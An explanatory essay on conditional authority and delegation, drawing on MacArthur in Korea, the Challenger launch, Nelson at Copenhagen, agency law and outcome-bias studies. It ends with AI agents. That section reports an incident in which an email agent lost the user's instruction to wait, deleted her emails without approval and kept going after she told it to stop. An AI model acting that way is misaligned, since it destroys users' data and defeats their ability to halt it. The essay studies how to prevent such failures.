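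Silence is only weak evidence that nothing has changed. Lee wrongly took Stuart's silence to mean that the Union army was still in Virginia. Suppose the manager is 90 per cent sure that her bridge is sound. If it isn't, the driver has a 50 per cent chance of noticing and, if he notices, an 80 per cent chance of ringing her. In a hundred such cases, the bridge would be unsound in ten, and she would get a call in about four of those. She would hear nothing in the other 96, and the bridge would be sound in 90 of them, so silence should raise her confidence from 90 to about 94 per cent. If she has snapped at drivers for ringing, and only one in five of those who notice a problem now rings, silence should raise it to only about 91 per cent, even though she will get fewer calls.

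The driver also has to interpret silence. If he messages the manager about the marks and hears nothing, she may have read the message and decided he can go, or she may be at lunch and not have seen it.

### MacArthur's permission to go north

In September 1950 a landing at Inchon broke the North Korean invasion of South Korea. The American general Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the United Nations forces from Tokyo, could now pursue the North Koreans across the 38th parallel, the old boundary between the two states. His superiors in Washington, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had to tell him whether he was allowed to do so.

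The policy began as NSC 81, a National Security Council draft that Lay (1950) circulated in *Memorandum by the Executive Secretary of the National Security Council (Lay)*. Under this draft, MacArthur could operate north of the parallel to destroy the North Korean army, provided that at the time no major Soviet or Chinese forces had entered North Korea, nobody had announced that they would, and nobody had threatened to resist him there. The drafters thought it unlikely that both powers would stay out, so they expected these conditions to fail.

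President Truman approved a revised version, NSC 81/1, on 11 September, and on 27 September the Chiefs sent MacArthur a directive with the same three conditions. They told him that the directive was not final, and that he must make special efforts to find out whether China or the Soviet Union threatened his objective and report any such threat urgently. They also ruled that "as a matter of policy" only Korean ground troops would operate near the Soviet and Manchurian borders.

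Two days later George Marshall, the Secretary of Defense, told MacArthur to feel "unhampered tactically and strategically" about going north. Marshall wanted to prevent a public announcement that the army would pause at the parallel, because the announcement might have forced an awkward vote at the United Nations. He did not mention the conditions, and MacArthur later said the message had given him extra latitude.

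The condition about threats failed first. On 3 October Chou En-lai, the Chinese foreign minister, told the Indian ambassador that China would send troops if American forces crossed the parallel, but not if only South Koreans did. Webb (1950), in *The Acting Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices*, passed this on to American embassies on the 5th, before the main American advance across the parallel. Truman suspected a bluff meant to sway the United Nations, and American officials distrusted the ambassador. They may have had good reason to, but the directive gave permission only if there was no threat, and made no exception for threats that Washington disbelieved.

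The Chiefs did send new instructions on 9 October, but these gave MacArthur more freedom.

| Instruction | If major Chinese forces fight south of the parallel | If major Chinese forces are north of it |
|---|---|---|
| Draft policy, early September | Continue while there is a reasonable chance of successful resistance | If they occupy the North, retake only the South |
| Directive, 27 September | Continue while there is a reasonable chance of successful resistance | The permission to operate there no longer applies |
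| Amendment, 9 October | Continue while, in MacArthur's judgement, there is a reasonable chance of success | The same |

As with Lee's two letters to Stuart, the reader has to guess whether the second instruction replaced the first or added to it. The amendment also covered Chinese forces that appeared "without prior announcement". Chou had arguably made an announcement, so the amendment arguably did not apply, but nobody in Washington seems to have pressed the point.

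Bradley (1950), in *Substance of Statements Made at Wake Island Conference on 15 October 1950*, recorded that MacArthur told Truman there was very little chance of intervention. MacArthur was wrong, but his estimate was not absurd that week. A Soviet message to the North Korean leader, *Cable, 8th Directorate of the USSR Armed Forces General Staff* (Wilson Center, 1950), shows that Chou had just described the Chinese troops as unready, without tanks and at least two months from having air cover, though China still sent them.

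On 24 October MacArthur ordered his commanders to drive north with all their forces and lifted his limit on non-Korean troops. According to the Army history on Korean War Online, he told them that he had imposed it only in case the enemy surrendered. The order conflicted with the Chiefs' own limit, which was meant to avoid provoking China and the Soviet Union. The Chiefs asked for his reasons the same day. He answered that South Korean troops were too weak to do the job alone, and that the phrase "as a matter of policy" in the Chiefs' limit left him room to depart from it. The Chiefs let the order stand, which he could reasonably take as consent.

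### The Chinese attack and the approval survives

The next day his troops took their first Chinese prisoners. On 28 October his command's intelligence staff still estimated that the best time for China to intervene had "long since passed", as quoted in Korean War Online's copy of the Army history. On 30 October MacArthur (1950) wrote only that resistance near the border had "somewhat stiffened" in *Message from Douglas MacArthur to Harry Truman*.

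MacArthur did then report that Chinese troops had entered Korea. A newspaper report of 8 November, *Chinese Intervention in Korea*, carried his statement to the United Nations, which named a Chinese regiment that had crossed the Yalu, the border river, on 16 October. But his private assessments changed with what he wanted. On 4 November he advised Washington against hasty conclusions. On 6 November, after Washington had held up his plan to bomb the Yalu bridges, he warned that men and supplies were pouring across them and threatening to destroy his forces. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1950) replied that this was considerably changed from his last report, and that he must tell them of important changes as they happened. They let him bomb the Korean end of the bridges, provided that he still found it essential to his forces' safety when he received their message. This condition was better designed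 than September's because it required a fresh check at a definite moment.

On 8 November the Chiefs told MacArthur, in the words of the September directive, that major Chinese forces appeared to have entered North Korea. They said his mission might need re-examining. According to *The Chinese Take a Hand*, a chapter of the Army history, he replied that the October amendment already covered the situation, and that stopping short of the border would destroy his army's morale and might turn the South Koreans against it. *A Time of Uncertainty*, from the Joint Chiefs' official history, records that two days before this reply he had said the Chinese had "completely changed the overall situation".

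Everyone who could have withdrawn the approval now knew that the condition had failed. *The Secretary of State to the United States Mission* (Acheson, 1950) shows that Acheson was already preparing for a Security Council debate on Chinese intervention. Yet when he chaired the National Security Council on the 9th in Truman's absence, the Council left MacArthur's directive unchanged and agreed that the State Department would explore negotiations.

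The members had reasons for not changing the mission. The Chiefs wanted to know China's aim first, and they could think of three possibilities, from protecting the power stations on the Yalu to driving the United Nations out of Korea. General Omar Bradley, their chairman, conceded that a line farther south would be easier to hold but feared that a retreat would damage South Korean morale. The Chinese had also just broken off the fighting and disappeared into the hills, which made waiting look safe. The Council's staff began a fuller study of the alternatives but never finished it. An adviser suggested sending a delegation to Tokyo, but Marshall did not want to distract MacArthur.

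Deference to MacArthur also played a part, since the Chiefs had doubted the Inchon landing and he had proved them wrong. In *The Korean War* (1967), General Matthew Ridgway remembered asking the air force chief, Hoyt Vandenberg, in early December why the Chiefs did not simply give MacArthur orders. Vandenberg answered that MacArthur would not obey the orders.

This in effect reversed the burden of proof. In September the Chiefs had made MacArthur's permission depend on China staying out, so once China was in, somebody should have had to justify carrying on. In November Washington instead looked for a strong enough reason to stop him, which nobody had because the number of Chinese troops was unknown. Acheson later wrote that the government had missed its "last chance to halt the march to disaster".

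MacArthur's defenders have a good case that he acted within his authority. The October amendment made his own judgement the test, he told his superiors that he meant to attack up to the border, and they did not change his directive. When the Council discussed how widely his troops were scattered, Bradley explained that MacArthur was carrying out his orders to occupy the whole country, and no one objected.

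MacArthur can be faulted for what he told his superiors. On 17 November he assured the American ambassador to South Korea that no more than 30,000 Chinese could have slipped into the North, because aircraft would have spotted a larger movement. Later counts put the number at around 300,000. Vanderpool, in *COMINT and the PRC Intervention in the Korean War*, argues that nobody who read the intercepted communications, including MacArthur's staff, should have been surprised. An approval that lasts as long as the commander sees a reasonable chance of success depends entirely on his estimates, and MacArthur's rose and fell too conveniently to be trusted. He had authority to attack, but he did not give his superiors the steady reporting they needed to decide whether he should keep it.

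As MacArthur's offensive opened on 24 November, the Chiefs told him that other United Nations members feared it would lead to a major clash with China, but they did not order him to stop. The Chinese attacked the following night. On 28 November, with his army in retreat, MacArthur finally referred the matter back to his superiors, declaring it "beyond the sphere of decision by the Theater Commander" in a message quoted by Korean War Online. Within six weeks of the Chinese attack, his forces had lost Seoul again.

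### The shuttle's backup seal

In Korea the superiors knew that the condition had failed, but many of the senior people who approved the final launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* did not know there was a condition.

The shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters came in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the burning gas inside. The second ring backed up the first. Tests showed that a joint could flex open at ignition and leave the second ring unable to seal, so in 1982 NASA reclassified the joints as having no dependable backup. Its rules required a backup, but officials waived the requirement in March 1983. The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by William Rogers, found in its 1986 report that engineers and managers kept treating the second ring as a backup, in conversation and on paper.

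On a flight in April 1985, gas burned past the first ring of a nozzle joint and damaged the second. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, imposed a launch constraint, which formally barred further flights until someone resolved the problem or justified going ahead. He then waived it for six flights in a row. According to the commission, the top officials who decided whether to launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

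The night before *Challenger*'s launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, argued against flying. The forecast was below freezing, and they had no experience of launching with the rings colder than 53 degrees Fahrenheit. Mulloy challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled them. The company wrote in its recommendation that the second ring would seat if the first did not. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the commission that the engineers had to prove the launch unsafe, when they normally had to show it was safe. A joint failed, and all seven crew members died.

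In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how engineers gradually came to accept damage to the joint, a process she calls the *normalization of deviance*. When they found unexpected damage, they studied it and concluded from tests and calculations that the joint could tolerate it. Once the shuttle had flown and returned, that damage counted as normal, and only worse damage on a later flight would be treated as a warning. Each waiver followed the official procedure, and each decision looked reasonable compared with the previous one, though the engineers would never have accepted the total increase in damage all at once. Vaughan rejects the idea that managers knowingly broke the rules to keep to a schedule.

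An uneventful flight is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose, with invented odds, that the joints will destroy the shuttle on either one flight in 1,000 or one in 25, and that both rates seem equally likely at first. The shuttle programme had flown 24 missions before *Challenger*'s last launch. The safer design would survive 24 flights 98 per cent of the time and the more dangerous one 38 per cent of the time, so those flights should raise confidence in the safer design only from 50 to 72 per cent. The calculation also leaves out the scorched rings recovered from earlier flights and the fact that the 25th launch was colder than any before it.

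Critics of Vaughan can point out that the damage never became normal to everyone. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned Thiokol's management in writing that the joints could cause a catastrophe with loss of life. Vaughan answers that he and his colleagues still went along with the case for flying until the last night, but people can go along because they expect to lose the argument. Her account may also be too kind to Mulloy. If custom had shaped his view of the risk, that helps explain why he signed the waivers more than why his superiors never heard of them. In its own 1986 inquiry, the House science committee put more weight on bad technical judgement than on bad communication, since plenty of people had the facts and misread them.

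### When practice drifts away from the rules

Mulloy's waivers were documented, but approvals can also go out of date without any record, because subordinates change how they work while the rules stay the same.

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, where both were helping to enforce a no-fly zone. All 26 people on board the helicopters died. The crew of an American radar plane was watching the area but did not stop the attack.

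Scott Snook, an army officer and organisational researcher, reconstructed the day in *Friendly Fire* (2000). Under the written orders, fighters had to sweep the zone for enemy aircraft before anyone else entered. In practice the helicopters often entered first, because their missions required it and waiting was inconvenient. They used an identification code meant for flying outside the zone and a radio frequency that the fighters were not on. The radar crew had grown used to leaving them on that frequency. None of this mattered while the helicopters and fighters stayed apart. When they met, the fighter pilots assumed that the zone held no friendly aircraft, since the orders allowed none in before the sweep, and mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters.

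Snook calls the slow separation of local practice from written procedure *practical drift*. Each group adapts the rules to its own work, usually sensibly, and assumes that the other groups still follow them. A manager makes the same assumption when she approves a plan from her desk. She may let a driver use a narrow bridge because the rules require oncoming trucks to wait for a signal, not knowing that drivers stopped waiting for it last winter.

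The theory explains accidents better than it predicts them. Local practice drifts in almost every organisation, mostly without harm and often for the better, and Snook studied a case he already knew had ended in disaster. He does show that to find out whether her assumptions hold, a superior has to watch the work or ask the people doing it what they actually do, rather than reread the rules.

### Expiry dates, signposts and gates

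MacArthur's permission to cross the 38th parallel had no end date. Korean War Online notes that the permission, given in September 1950, was still in force in February 1951, after China had driven him back across the parallel, and that Acheson had to ask Marshall to consider revising it. An approval with an expiry date ends unless somebody renews it.

Hospitals have tested this with urinary catheters, which often stay in after the patient stops needing them and cause an infection. Under a *stop order*, staff remove the catheter after a set time or once the stated reasons no longer apply, unless a doctor renews it. In a systematic review and meta-analysis of reminder systems, Meddings and colleagues (2010) found that reminders and stop orders together cut infections by about half and the time patients spent with a catheter by more than a third. Most of the studies compared wards before and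 after the change, so other improvements may explain some of the reduction. In a randomised trial of 692 patients, Loeb and colleagues (2008) found that stop orders shortened catheter use by more than a day but did not reduce infections. Expiry therefore seems to end approvals whose reasons no longer apply, although the benefit to patients is less certain.

Expiry can also end good approvals, so it works best where stopping is safe. If the manager's approval lapses at four o'clock while the truck is in the middle of the bridge, the driver should keep going.

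A date only roughly indicates when the facts will change, so a superior may prefer to name the facts themselves. James Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) sets out a method for this, based on work he and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had done for the US Army. Planners list a plan's assumptions and pick out those that are both *load-bearing*, meaning the plan would have to change if they failed, and *vulnerable*, meaning they could fail within the plan's lifetime. For each, they choose *signposts*, events that would show the assumption weakening. They also plan *shaping actions* to help keep it true and *hedging actions* to prepare for its failure.

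The manager might choose water reaching a particular bolt as a signpost, sandbag the approach road as a shaping action, and keep a smaller truck ready on the far bank as a hedge. Scrape marks on a pier would be another signpost, but a loose handrail is too weak a sign. Dewar supports the method mainly with examples and experience. Few organisations will plan the same campaign twice, so controlled comparisons would be hard to run.

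Korea shows the method's limits. The three conditions of September 1950 were excellent signposts, and on 8 November the Chiefs recognised that one of them had appeared, but they had not decided in advance what to do if it did. If they had written in September that American troops would halt and wait for new orders if major Chinese forces entered, MacArthur would have had to argue for continuing. The Chiefs would also have had to keep that instruction unchanged on 9 October.

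Fixed points for renewed approval are meant to force such an argument. NASA held a flight readiness review before every launch, including *Challenger*'s, and Mulloy renewed his waiver each time. Such a review adds little safety if the person renewing the approval also wants the flight to go ahead and the people above him never see the reason for the hold.

Airlines use a stricter gate. A crew coming in to land must have the aircraft at the right speed and on the right path by a set height, commonly 1,000 feet in cloud, or climb away and try again. The rule leaves little to interpret, and pilots can check it on their instruments. Even so, the Flight Safety Foundation found in a 2017 report on go-around decisions that crews climbed away from only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches. Most of the others landed safely, and those crews presumably learned that they could do it again. The manager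 would do better to have her watchman keep the barrier down until she has heard what the driver can see.

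## Ratification and blame after the act

If a driver acts without authority, his manager can still approve the act afterwards. Lawyers call this *ratification*.

Suppose she told him he could hire the ferry if the bridge was closed. He hears at a petrol station that it is closed and books the ferry for a week in the depot's name, without driving the last mile to check. The bridge is in fact open. Under the American Law Institute's test, he had no actual authority, because a rumour at a petrol station did not make his belief reasonable.

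The manager can ratify the booking only because he made it on her behalf. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* describes a case in which a company sent an unlawful text-message advertisement. The plaintiff sued five other companies instead, claiming they had ratified the message. The court held that they could not have ratified it because the sender had not acted as their agent.

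She must also know the material facts. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.7 Ratification*, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" to approve, made with full knowledge of all relevant events. She doesn't have to approve in words. According to Harris's *Ratification, Constructive Consent, and the US Supreme Court*, a principal who knows the facts also ratifies by trying to take advantage of the act or by waiting too long to object.

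The booking then takes effect as if the driver had been authorized all along. The manager must pay the ferryman his fee, and he must provide her with the ferry. *Authorization By Ratification*, a chapter of an older treatise, defends this as fair to the ferryman because he gets the bargain he thought he had made.

### When the second approval rests on the same mistake

That evening the driver tells the manager that the bridge was closed, so he booked the ferry. "Fine," she says, "keep the booking." The next morning another driver arrives over the bridge.

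Because the bridge was open, her first approval did not cover the booking, and her second may not bind her either. Under section 4.06 of the *Restatement (Third)*, a ratification does not bind someone who made it without knowing the material facts and was unaware that she did not know them. Section 2314 of the California Civil Code similarly lets a principal rescind a ratification made with "imperfect knowledge" of those facts.

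The section 4.06 rule protects a manager only if she thought she knew the facts. If she had said, "I have no idea whether the bridge was closed, but keep the booking," she would have accepted the risk of being wrong. She also has to act on what she learns. If she learns on Tuesday that the bridge is open and still sends a truck by ferry on Wednesday, she takes advantage of the booking and so ratifies it again, this time knowing the facts.

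The ferryman may also have a claim. Page, in *Necessity Of Full Knowledge Of Facts*, doubts that a principal can undo a mistaken ratification at the expense of someone who has acted on it in good faith. If the ferryman turned another customer away after the manager confirmed the booking, she may have to pay him despite her mistake.

Much of this trouble comes from how the driver reported the facts. Open Casebook's *Stockholder Ratification Doctrine* summarises a related rule, under which an agent who wants his principal's consent to a breach of his duty to her must disclose every material fact that he knows or should know. The driver should have said "a man at the petrol station told me it was closed", which would have prompted her to ask whether he had looked.

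### Authority, reasonableness and loss

Ratification mostly determines who bears the loss. It doesn't change whether the driver was careful, because nothing the manager says on Monday evening changes what the driver knew that afternoon. Whether the driver had authority, whether he acted reasonably and who bears the loss are separate questions, and the answers often differ.

| What the driver did | Did he have authority? | Was he reasonable? | Who bears the loss? |
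|---|---|---|---|
| He read a slipped gauge twice, crossed and damaged the truck. | Probably | Yes | The depot |
| He booked the ferry on a rumour. The manager knew this and kept the booking. | Not then, but the law treats him as if he had | No | The depot |
| He booked the ferry on a rumour, and she rejected the booking. | No | No | The ferryman or the driver |
| She had forbidden the ferry, but the cattle were starving, he could not reach her, and he booked it. | No | Yes | The ferryman or the driver, unless she ratifies |

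(The last two rows assume that she had done nothing to make the driver look authorised to the ferryman.)

The driver in the last row did what a sensible manager would have wanted, but he still needs his own manager to approve it afterwards. She may be tempted to wait for the outcome before deciding. In the earlier example, a crossing gained 10 with a probability of 0.9 and lost 30 otherwise, so it was worth 6 on average. If she approves the successes and leaves him with the losses, the same crossing is worth 9 to her and −3 to him. A driver who notices this will stop taking risks that she would want him to take. The law gives him some protection by treating a long silence as approval, but only if she knows the facts.

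### Nelson at Copenhagen

On 2 April 1801, Vice-Admiral Horatio Nelson seemed in much the same position as that last driver. Britain had sent a fleet under Sir Hyde Parker to break up the armed neutrality, a league of northern powers. Nelson, his second in command, attacked the Danish line at Copenhagen while Parker's division was still about four miles away. The naval historian Alfred Thayer Mahan writes in *The Life of Nelson, Vol. II* that mishaps in the shallows cut Nelson's effective line from twelve ships to nine.

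According to History Today's *Nelson's Victory at Copenhagen*, gun smoke obscured Parker's view, but he could see distress signals from the grounded ships. At about 1.15 p.m. he hoisted the signal to break off the action. Nelson had his lieutenant acknowledge it but not repeat it to the other ships, and kept his own signal for close action flying. Colonel William Stewart, who was beside him, recalled that Nelson put a telescope to his blind eye and said, "I really do not see the signal."

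Nelson's captains had to choose between Parker's signal and his. Rear-Admiral Graves repeated Parker's signal but left Nelson's up and stayed where he was. Captain Riou's frigates obeyed Parker, and a Danish shot killed Riou as his ship turned away. By two o'clock most of the Danish line had stopped firing.

Nelson may not have disobeyed. Parker's secretary, Scott, said the admirals had agreed beforehand that the signal would give Nelson "the option of retiring, if he thought fit". Robert Otway, the captain of Parker's flagship, set out by boat for Nelson's ship, reportedly with a message that Nelson could ignore the signal.

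Mahan doubts that Nelson knew of any such option. Some hours after the battle, Nelson said that he had fought contrary to orders and might be hanged. That could have been showmanship, but almost a year later he told Lord Minto that obeying the signals would have lost everything, and Minto's account mentions no option. Parker was by then facing censure and talk of an inquiry, so he had good reason to tell the Admiralty about an agreement. Mahan also argues that Nelson was too generous to hide a fact that would have helped Parker, but this argument is weaker because Mahan plainly adores Nelson.

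Riou's death is better evidence about what the captains knew, because he evidently did not know that he could stay, whatever the admirals had agreed. Parker hoisted the signal before Otway reached Nelson. If Nelson first heard of the option to stay from Otway, then when he refused the signal, he had permission to fight on but believed that he did not, like the driver who crosses a low river that he thinks is high.

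The government made Nelson a viscount after the victory, but the Danes could have won. Stewart thought that when the signal went up the battle "had certainly not declared itself in favour of either side". After a defeat, the Admiralty would have asked why Nelson kept nine ships under fire against a plain signal from his commander, and his joke with the telescope would have been the worst evidence against him. Scott's story, which after the victory excused Parker for making the signal, would instead have been Nelson's defence.

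The case for staying does not depend on the victory. Nelson could see the Danish fire at close range and Parker could not. Mahan argues that damaged ships would have had to withdraw through difficult channels under the guns of an enemy encouraged by the retreat. If so, Nelson would have been right to stay even if he had lost, though knowing that he won makes this easier to accept.

Nelson's victory does not show that Britain needed to fight. *Why Nelson should have deployed his good eye* (2001), a book review in Times Higher Education, suggests that the battle was a "tragic error" because intelligence reached the fleet too late. Tsar Paul of Russia, the league's leading figure, had died in March.

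### Judging a decision by its result

Psychologists have measured how much people's opinion of a decision depends on its result. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a man of 55 has chest pain that has forced him to stop working. An operation would relieve it and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it, and his physician decides to operate. The students read two versions of the case, several cases apart, one in which the operation succeeded and one in which the man died.

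Further experiments made it harder to assume that the decision-maker knew something the students did not. In one, a man chose between a certain $200 and an 80 per cent chance of $300, and the students learned that a fair roulette wheel determined the gamble's outcome. They rated his thinking on a scale from −30 to 30.

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the heart case online with 692 people. Each person read only one version, so nobody could compare the two or remember an earlier answer.

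| Decision | Scale | Rating after a good result | Rating after a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician chooses surgery, 1988 | −3 to 3 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Patient chooses surgery, 1988 | −3 to 3 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Man takes the gamble for $300, 1988 | −30 to 30 | 7.5 | −6.5 |
| Physician chooses surgery, 2023 | −3 to 3 | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Patient chooses surgery, 2023 | −3 to 3 | 1.76 | 0.90 |

The students' ratings of the man's thinking were affected even by how a gamble he turned down would have ended. When he took the certain $200, they rated his thinking at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

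Another of the 1988 experiments tested delegation. Students said how willing they would be to let a classmate choose between two decks for both of them, where a red card won each of them $20. The classmate drew first from a deck of unknown composition and then from an ordinary one. When both draws won, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose again and one became less willing. When both lost, three became more willing and 12 less. Yet the losing classmate had reasoned better, because a black card is a reason to leave an unknown deck, and the winning classmate had left it after drawing a red one.

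Baron and Hershey call this *outcome bias*, and most of their students agreed that it was a mistake. Of the eight they asked after the first experiment, seven said that results should not count, yet results had affected those seven students' ratings. By contrast, in the 2023 replication by Aiyer and colleagues, only 44 people said that they should not take the result into account, and they too gave higher ratings after a success (1.71, against 0.96 after a failure). Most of the others thought that results should count, so they were following their own standard. The replication tested only one medical scenario. Nobody rated the decision without knowing a result, so the study cannot show whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them.

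People are often right to consider results when they judge a decision. Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result is evidence of a bad decision when the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew, especially if the decision-maker has a reason to lie about it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the manager's drivers are careful and lose a truck on one crossing in 1,000, while the rest are careless and lose one in 100. If a driver loses a truck, the probability that he is careless rises from 50 to 91 per cent. If he gets across, it falls only to 49.8 per cent. The manager learns more from a success that was unlikely, which may be why the Joint Chiefs gave MacArthur so much credit for Inchon.

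The inference weakens as she learns more about the decision. If she has a photograph of the gauge as the driver saw it, and knows what else he checked, she can learn nothing more about his judgement from the wreck, though she may learn something about the gauge. Baron and Hershey suggest that when a decision goes badly, we re-examine it from the decision-maker's point of view. She could go further and give the driver's account to another manager who doesn't know whether the truck got across.

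### Delegating to avoid blame

A superior can also try to ensure before the act that someone else will be blamed. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) studied this with students in Zurich, who played in groups of four. Player A could choose a fair split, which gave everyone 5 points, or an unfair one, which gave 9 each to A and B and 1 each to the other two. A could also hand the choice to B, who could not refuse it. One of the two remaining players could then give up a point to take as many as seven from the others. In a variant, A could leave the choice to a die roll instead of to B.

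| How the unfair split came about | Average points taken from A | Average points taken from B |
|---|---|---|
| A chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| A handed the choice to B, who chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A handed the choice to a die, which picked it | 2.98 | 0.68 |

A avoided more than two thirds of the punishment for an unfair split by delegating to B. Leaving the choice to a die reduced A's punishment less, perhaps because people prefer to blame a person. When somebody could punish them, 56 per cent of A players delegated, compared with 17 per cent when nobody could. Delegating also earned A the most, at 5.93 points on average, against 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one. When other students played ten rounds, the punishers did not learn to blame A more, and the A players delegated more often over the rounds.

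Bartling and Fischbacher propose that people blame each player according to how much he raised the probability of the unfair result. In another variant, A could only choose the fair split or delegate. Students who had not played guessed, on average, that 62 per cent of A players would delegate and that 39 per cent of B players would then be unfair. The chance of an unfair split was therefore about 24 per cent at the start. It rose to 39 per cent when A delegated and to 100 per cent when B chose the unfair split. A accounted for 15 points of this 76-point rise, or about a fifth. This measure predicted punishment better than the result or the players' intentions did. But A received 35 per cent of the punishment given to A and B, so people held the delegator more responsible than the measure implies.

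A manager who says "use your judgement about the river" to avoid responsibility for sending a truck into it can therefore expect people to blame mostly the driver. But her case differs from the experiment in three ways. Everyone in the experiment could see that A had handed over the choice, whereas people can argue about how much discretion a vague approval gave the driver. B also knew exactly what the result of each split would be, while the driver may be guessing about the bridge. Finally, the players who punished had lost points themselves, unlike an employer or a court.

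Her vague instruction may not protect the depot either. If she left the crossing to the driver's judgement, he probably had authority to cross, so the depot bears the loss even if everyone blames him. He can protect himself by messaging her from the near bank: "The water is between the two lines. Do you want me to cross?"

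## How AI agents are given conditional authority, and how often they exceed it

People who give an AI agent a task also give it conditional approval, usually in a sentence or two of ordinary language. For example, a user might ask an agent to go through her inbox and suggest what to delete, but to delete nothing until she agrees. Her instruction is one of three sources of the agent's authority.

| Source | Who sets it | In the inbox example |
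|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The user | Suggest deletions, but delete nothing until I agree |
| Published rules | The company that developed the model | Take special care before destructive actions |
| Technical permissions | Whoever connected the AI agent to the mailbox | Read, archive and delete any message |

The technical permissions are the broadest of the three and the only ones that the mail software enforces. They determine what the AI agent is able to do, but not what it is authorized to do. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that an agent can hold valid credentials and still lack the authority for a particular request.

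Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, explains why organisations rarely close the gap between what an agent can do and what it is authorised to do. They grant permissions by role and change them slowly, but reassign tasks every hour. An AI agent working on one software release may therefore be able to cancel every job in the project. Human staff can also do more than their tasks require. An engineer who restarts another team's service without being asked has acted without authority, even if the system allowed it.

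### What the developers' rules say

OpenAI sets out its rules in the Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as its formal framework for how its models should behave. Since a September 2025 revision, the Spec has required models to act within an agreed scope of autonomy, which covers which sub-goals a model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, what data and credentials it may use, and when it must pause for approval.

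Anthropic's constitution serves the same purpose for its Claude models. Anthropic also issues narrower guidelines, which it intends never to conflict with the constitution. In the January 2026 version of the constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to be especially careful before destructive actions, because that is when a person's confirmation is most likely to be worth waiting for.

It also covers relayed approvals. If another AI agent passes on an approval that it had no authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that somebody approved, not as the approval itself. Passing an approval down a chain cannot broaden it. Similarly, a driver who hears from a colleague that "she says you can cross" has only a report, and the colleague may have misheard her or asked about a different bridge.

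*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) gives a reason for such caution. Subordinates have a "zone of indifference", a range of instructions they carry out without thinking. In a long chain of AI agents, a small misunderstanding can pass from one to the next because each complies.

These rules shape how a model tends to behave, but they don't block any actions. The model still has to recognise that an action is destructive or outside its scope, and keep track of the user's condition while it works.

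### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, reported on X that an AI agent had deleted her emails without her approval. She had asked OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers, to suggest emails to archive or delete and to take no action until she told it to. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the software had to compress the earlier conversation to fit the model's context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. By her account, the compressed version left out her instruction to wait. The agent started deleting emails and continued when she told it from her phone to stop, so she ran to the computer to stop it there.

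Yue's condition still applied, and she had never agreed to any deletion, so the AI agent had no permission on any reading of her words. A human assistant who forgot the condition would be careless and could be told to write it down next time. That advice does little for an AI agent if the software discards its notes.

A condition like this is safer when technical permissions enforce it. With read-only access, the AI agent could have suggested deletions but not made them, no matter how much of the conversation it lost. Yue would then have had to delete the emails herself or give the agent permission to delete them after seeing the list, but that extra step is minor compared with losing an inbox.

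### Authority that holds only while its conditions hold

Several researchers want software to enforce conditions as well as permissions. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) treats delegation as a contract whose terms the software rechecks at every request. The terms can include a time limit, a restriction to certain files, a ban on passing the authority on, and a requirement that several people approve.

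In their example, Bob delegates to an AI agent for one hour. The agent works in a session attached to his engineering department, which also owns a folder of design documents. The software lets the agent read the folder only if Bob may read it himself, his delegation is still in force, and the session is still attached to that department. When the hour ends, the agent loses access without anyone having to notice or object.

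*Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) proposes a *delegation envelope*, the set of actions that an AI agent may take without asking. An action is inside the envelope if it meets conditions on what the user asked for, what evidence the agent may rely on, what method it may use, and whose authority it needs.

Suppose an employee tells an AI agent to rebook a trip because a vendor has moved a meeting. The new flight must arrive before the meeting starts, and the agent must use the current travel policy and fares less than 15 minutes old. Before it holds a seat, it should look up the current booking, check the policy and compare the other flights. It should release the seat if the change needs approval and nobody gives it. It may act alone only on domestic flights in the same cabin that add no more than 200 to the fare. If a fare is close to that limit, the agent asks. If the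 flight is international, it must get approval or leave the booking unchanged.

The AI agent often can't be sure that an action meets all four conditions, so Armesto and Kolb add a version with probabilities. Let *R*(*a*) be the severity of action *a*. The AI agent may take the action alone if

Pr(*a* meets all four conditions, given what the AI agent knows) ≥ *α*(*R*(*a*))

where the threshold *α* never falls as severity rises. Greater risk therefore demands greater certainty that the action is authorised. Tomašev and colleagues similarly want stricter limits on acts that nobody can undo, such as deleting a database or sending an email outside the company, than on drafting the email.

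The rule for the bridge, *L*/(*G* + *L*), can supply the threshold that Armesto and Kolb leave unspecified. If holding a seat gains 10 when authorised and loses 30 when not, the threshold is 0.75. If buying the ticket gains 10 but could lose 190, it is 0.95. If the AI agent is 95 per cent sure of each of the four conditions, and they are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.95 to the power of 4, or about 81 per cent. The agent may therefore hold the seat but must ask before buying the ticket, even though it is fairly sure of each condition.

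Steps that are each permitted can also be forbidden in combination. A clerk may be allowed to draft payments and to approve payments, but not to approve a payment he drafted. The limits on an agent's authority therefore need to cover sequences of actions as well as single actions.

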